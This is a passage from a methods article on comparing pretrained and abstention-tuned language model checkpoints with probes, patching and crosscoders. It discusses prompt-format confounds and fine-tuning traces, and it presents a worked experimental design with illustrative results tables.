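The first bracket is an effect of the prompt, and the second is an effect of training. To make the first zero, the researcher has to give both checkpoints exactly the same tokens, including instructions, worked examples and the special markers of a chat template, and record activations at the same position.

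Using the same prompt format for both checkpoints can make the input unrealistic for one of them. A pretrained model may never have learned what chat markers mean, and plain text is an unusual input for a chat model. Running both formats on both checkpoints shows whether the conclusion depends on the format. The problem is smaller if the base checkpoint is already a chat model, because both checkpoints can use its normal template.

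A probe also needs to be fitted in the format where it will be used. Mendi and Bent fitted probes on three-line versions of conversations, and the probes scored near chance on full conversations, even in the same model. If a researcher fits a probe on plain text and applies it to a tuned checkpoint in chat format, a failure may be due to the change of format rather than to tuning.

Even when both checkpoints receive identical prompts, the answer options can themselves lead a model to abstain. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025, revised 2026), Ling, Liu and colleagues gave three commercial models logic problems whose correct answer was always true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular"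 or "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect. In one case, the model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

Without the "Unknown" option, the models solved about 66% of the problems on which they had abstained. Ling and colleagues take this as evidence that the models could have answered, but guessing between two options is right half the time. If the models could solve a share $k$ of these problems and guessed on the rest, then $k + (1-k)/2 = 0.66$, which gives $k = 0.32$, or about a third. The models also chose "Unknown" far more often when it was the correct answer, so their abstentions were not arbitrary.

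The main concern when comparing checkpoints is that training changes how a model responds to the extra option. In Olmo 3 7B, adding the option raised the probability of "Unknown" more in the supervised instruction-tuned version than in the pretrained version. Smaller Gemma 4 models also chose the option more often after general instruction tuning, although this difference mostly disappeared in the largest models. A rise in abstention after tuning could therefore reflect a greater tendency to choose a third option. A study can test this by replacing "I don't know" with an unrelated word in some prompts and comparing the results with those from questions that offer no such option.

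Text that the models generate also makes their inputs unequal. Once the tuned checkpoint has written "I don't know", a probe can detect the abstention from the text. Even ordinary replies can affect a probe. When Kamiński and colleagues removed Granite 4.1 8B's earlier replies from its conversations, the AUC of a probe trained on single questions rose from 0.789 to 0.829.

The simplest solution is to take activations at the last token of the question, before either checkpoint generates anything. To study a later position, a researcher can run both checkpoints on the same response, such as the base checkpoint's answer. The inputs then match, but the response may be one the tuned checkpoint would never have generated.

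### When a refit probe detects the training itself

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, shows how misleading a rise in a refit probe's score can be. In an experiment that did not involve abstention, Zolfaghari used LoRA to fine-tune two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible but wrong answers. Probes separated the activations of the two versions almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.9997 or higher. On the models before fine-tuning, the best probes reached only 0.725 to 0.838.

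Zolfaghari doesn't conclude that training strengthened an internal representation of honesty, because fine-tuning itself leaves traces. In a control experiment, two versions trained on random data unrelated to honesty were just as easy to tell apart, with AUCs of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards.

The comparison with the original models also changes both the training and whether the activations come from one model or two. Before fine-tuning, both groups of activations came from the same model, so a probe could only use differences between the correct and wrong answers. Afterwards, the groups came from different models, so it could also use any difference between the two sets of weights. The AUC should therefore rise even if neither version represents honesty any better.

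The cosine similarity between the direction of the trace and the direction for correct versus wrong answers was mostly below 0.05, so the trace may not explain the whole result. However, when Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the AUC of the original direction fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Steering along that direction gave no reliable evidence that it affected the answers, partly because the steering strengths that changed anything also made the text incoherent. Shuffled-label probes had scored at chance throughout, which again shows that this control rules out little.

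Abstention studies can avoid the most obvious form of this error by using a probe to separate known from unknown questions within one checkpoint. A trace that is the same for every question can't help such a probe, but abstention tuning also leaves traces that vary by question. The tuned checkpoint may have memorised which training questions had "I don't know" as their target, or learned that questions on certain topics usually do. Testing on new questions rules out the first possibility, and testing on new topics makes the second less likely.

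A refit probe may also detect that the model is about to say "I don't know", whatever the reason. To measure this effect, a researcher needs a second model that learned to say it regardless of whether it knows the answer.

### A worked design

The following design tests supervised abstention tuning on a pretrained model with about 8 billion parameters. Its numbers are illustrative except those attributed to a published study.

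The researcher first teaches the model to answer short questions in a fixed format, without abstentions, and saves the result as the base checkpoint, so later training doesn't have to teach the format. The researcher then samples ten answers to each question in a large set about people, films and cities, and uses them to select 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown questions. Three kinds of training run start from the base checkpoint, with the same questions and settings.

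| Run | Target for known questions | Target for unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | The base checkpoint's own answer | "I don't know" |
| Shuffled labels | "I don't know" for a random half, its own answer for the rest | "I don't know" for a random half, its own answer for the rest |
| No abstentions | The base checkpoint's own answer | The base checkpoint's own answer, although it is wrong |

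Training on the model's own answers avoids teaching it new facts. The run without abstentions shows what further training on these questions does by itself. The run with shuffled labels shows what changes when the model learns to say "I don't know" regardless of whether it knows the answer. Laubrock's random labels served a similar purpose for judgments of authorship.

Shuffling should happen within each topic, so that "I don't know" is equally common for people, films and cities. It should also preserve the overall share of abstentions, which affects the threshold. When Mendi and Bent raised the proportion of training examples in which the assistant speaks from 13% to 50%, the macro-F1 score for its decisions fell from 0.455 to 0.357, but the AUC after the 50% run was 0.66, about the same as the 0.637 before training.

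Each kind of training run needs several random seeds, say five. In Mendi and Bent's reinforcement-learning experiments, results varied more between seeds with the same reward than between the two rewards they were comparing. Each training run therefore counts as one data point, and testing one checkpoint on thousands of questions doesn't replace repeating the training with another seed.

The test set contains 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown questions on topics, such as rivers and medicines, that appear in neither the tuning data nor the probes' training data. Each question has the same label at every checkpoint compared. With this many questions, an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.01.

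Before looking at any result from the tuned checkpoints, the researcher chooses the layer and token position on the base checkpoint and writes down what would count as evidence for each explanation. Kamiński and colleagues similarly recorded their decision rules before each analysis, although they amended one rule before running that analysis.

The researcher first measures behaviour, by computing the log-odds of "I don't know" on every test question and converting the AUC to $d'$. If $d'$ is no higher in the abstention runs than in the shuffled runs, tuning has not made the model better at choosing when to abstain, and the other methods have no improvement to explain.

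Next come the wording baseline, the frozen probe and the refit probe. The results might look like this, averaged over seeds:

| Checkpoint | AUC from wording | Frozen probe (AUC) | Refit probe (AUC) | $d'$ of the model's abstention scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| No abstentions | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Abstention | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 1.10 |

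The refit probe's AUC rises by 0.06 after abstention tuning but by only 0.03 after tuning with shuffled labels, so half the rise doesn't depend on labels that match the model's knowledge. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.01, the remaining 0.03 is nearly five standard errors, which would be good evidence that abstention tuning made information about the model's knowledge easier to decode.

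It would not show that the model needs that extra information. An AUC of 0.80 corresponds to a $d'$ of 1.19, so the base checkpoint's signal was already strong enough to support the tuned model's score of 1.10, and a better readout could explain the whole improvement.

To test this, the researcher patches the base checkpoint's activations into the tuned checkpoint, first at the name and then at the later words of the question, and compares the results with the earlier table of predictions. If $d'$ stays near 1.10 in both cases, the improvement doesn't depend on a change at either place. The same patches on the shuffled checkpoints show how much disturbance comes from combining two models.

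Crosscoders come last because they require the most resources and produce many candidates that need further testing. Besides comparing the base and abstention checkpoints, the researcher can train a crosscoder on the shuffled and abstention checkpoints. Both have learned to write "I don't know", so they should share a latent for the phrase. A good candidate for a new knowledge-awareness signal would be a latent that is exclusive to the abstention checkpoint, separates known from unknown questions on new topics, and recurs across seeds. The researcher would then remove that latent and check whether $d'$ falls.

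The shuffled runs are an imperfect control because their labels follow no rule. The model can only fit them by memorising individual questions, which may damage recall more than real abstention tuning does. The researcher should therefore check how many known questions each run can still answer when the prompt requires an answer. If the shuffled runs have lost much more knowledge than the abstention runs, a difference between their probes could reflect that loss.
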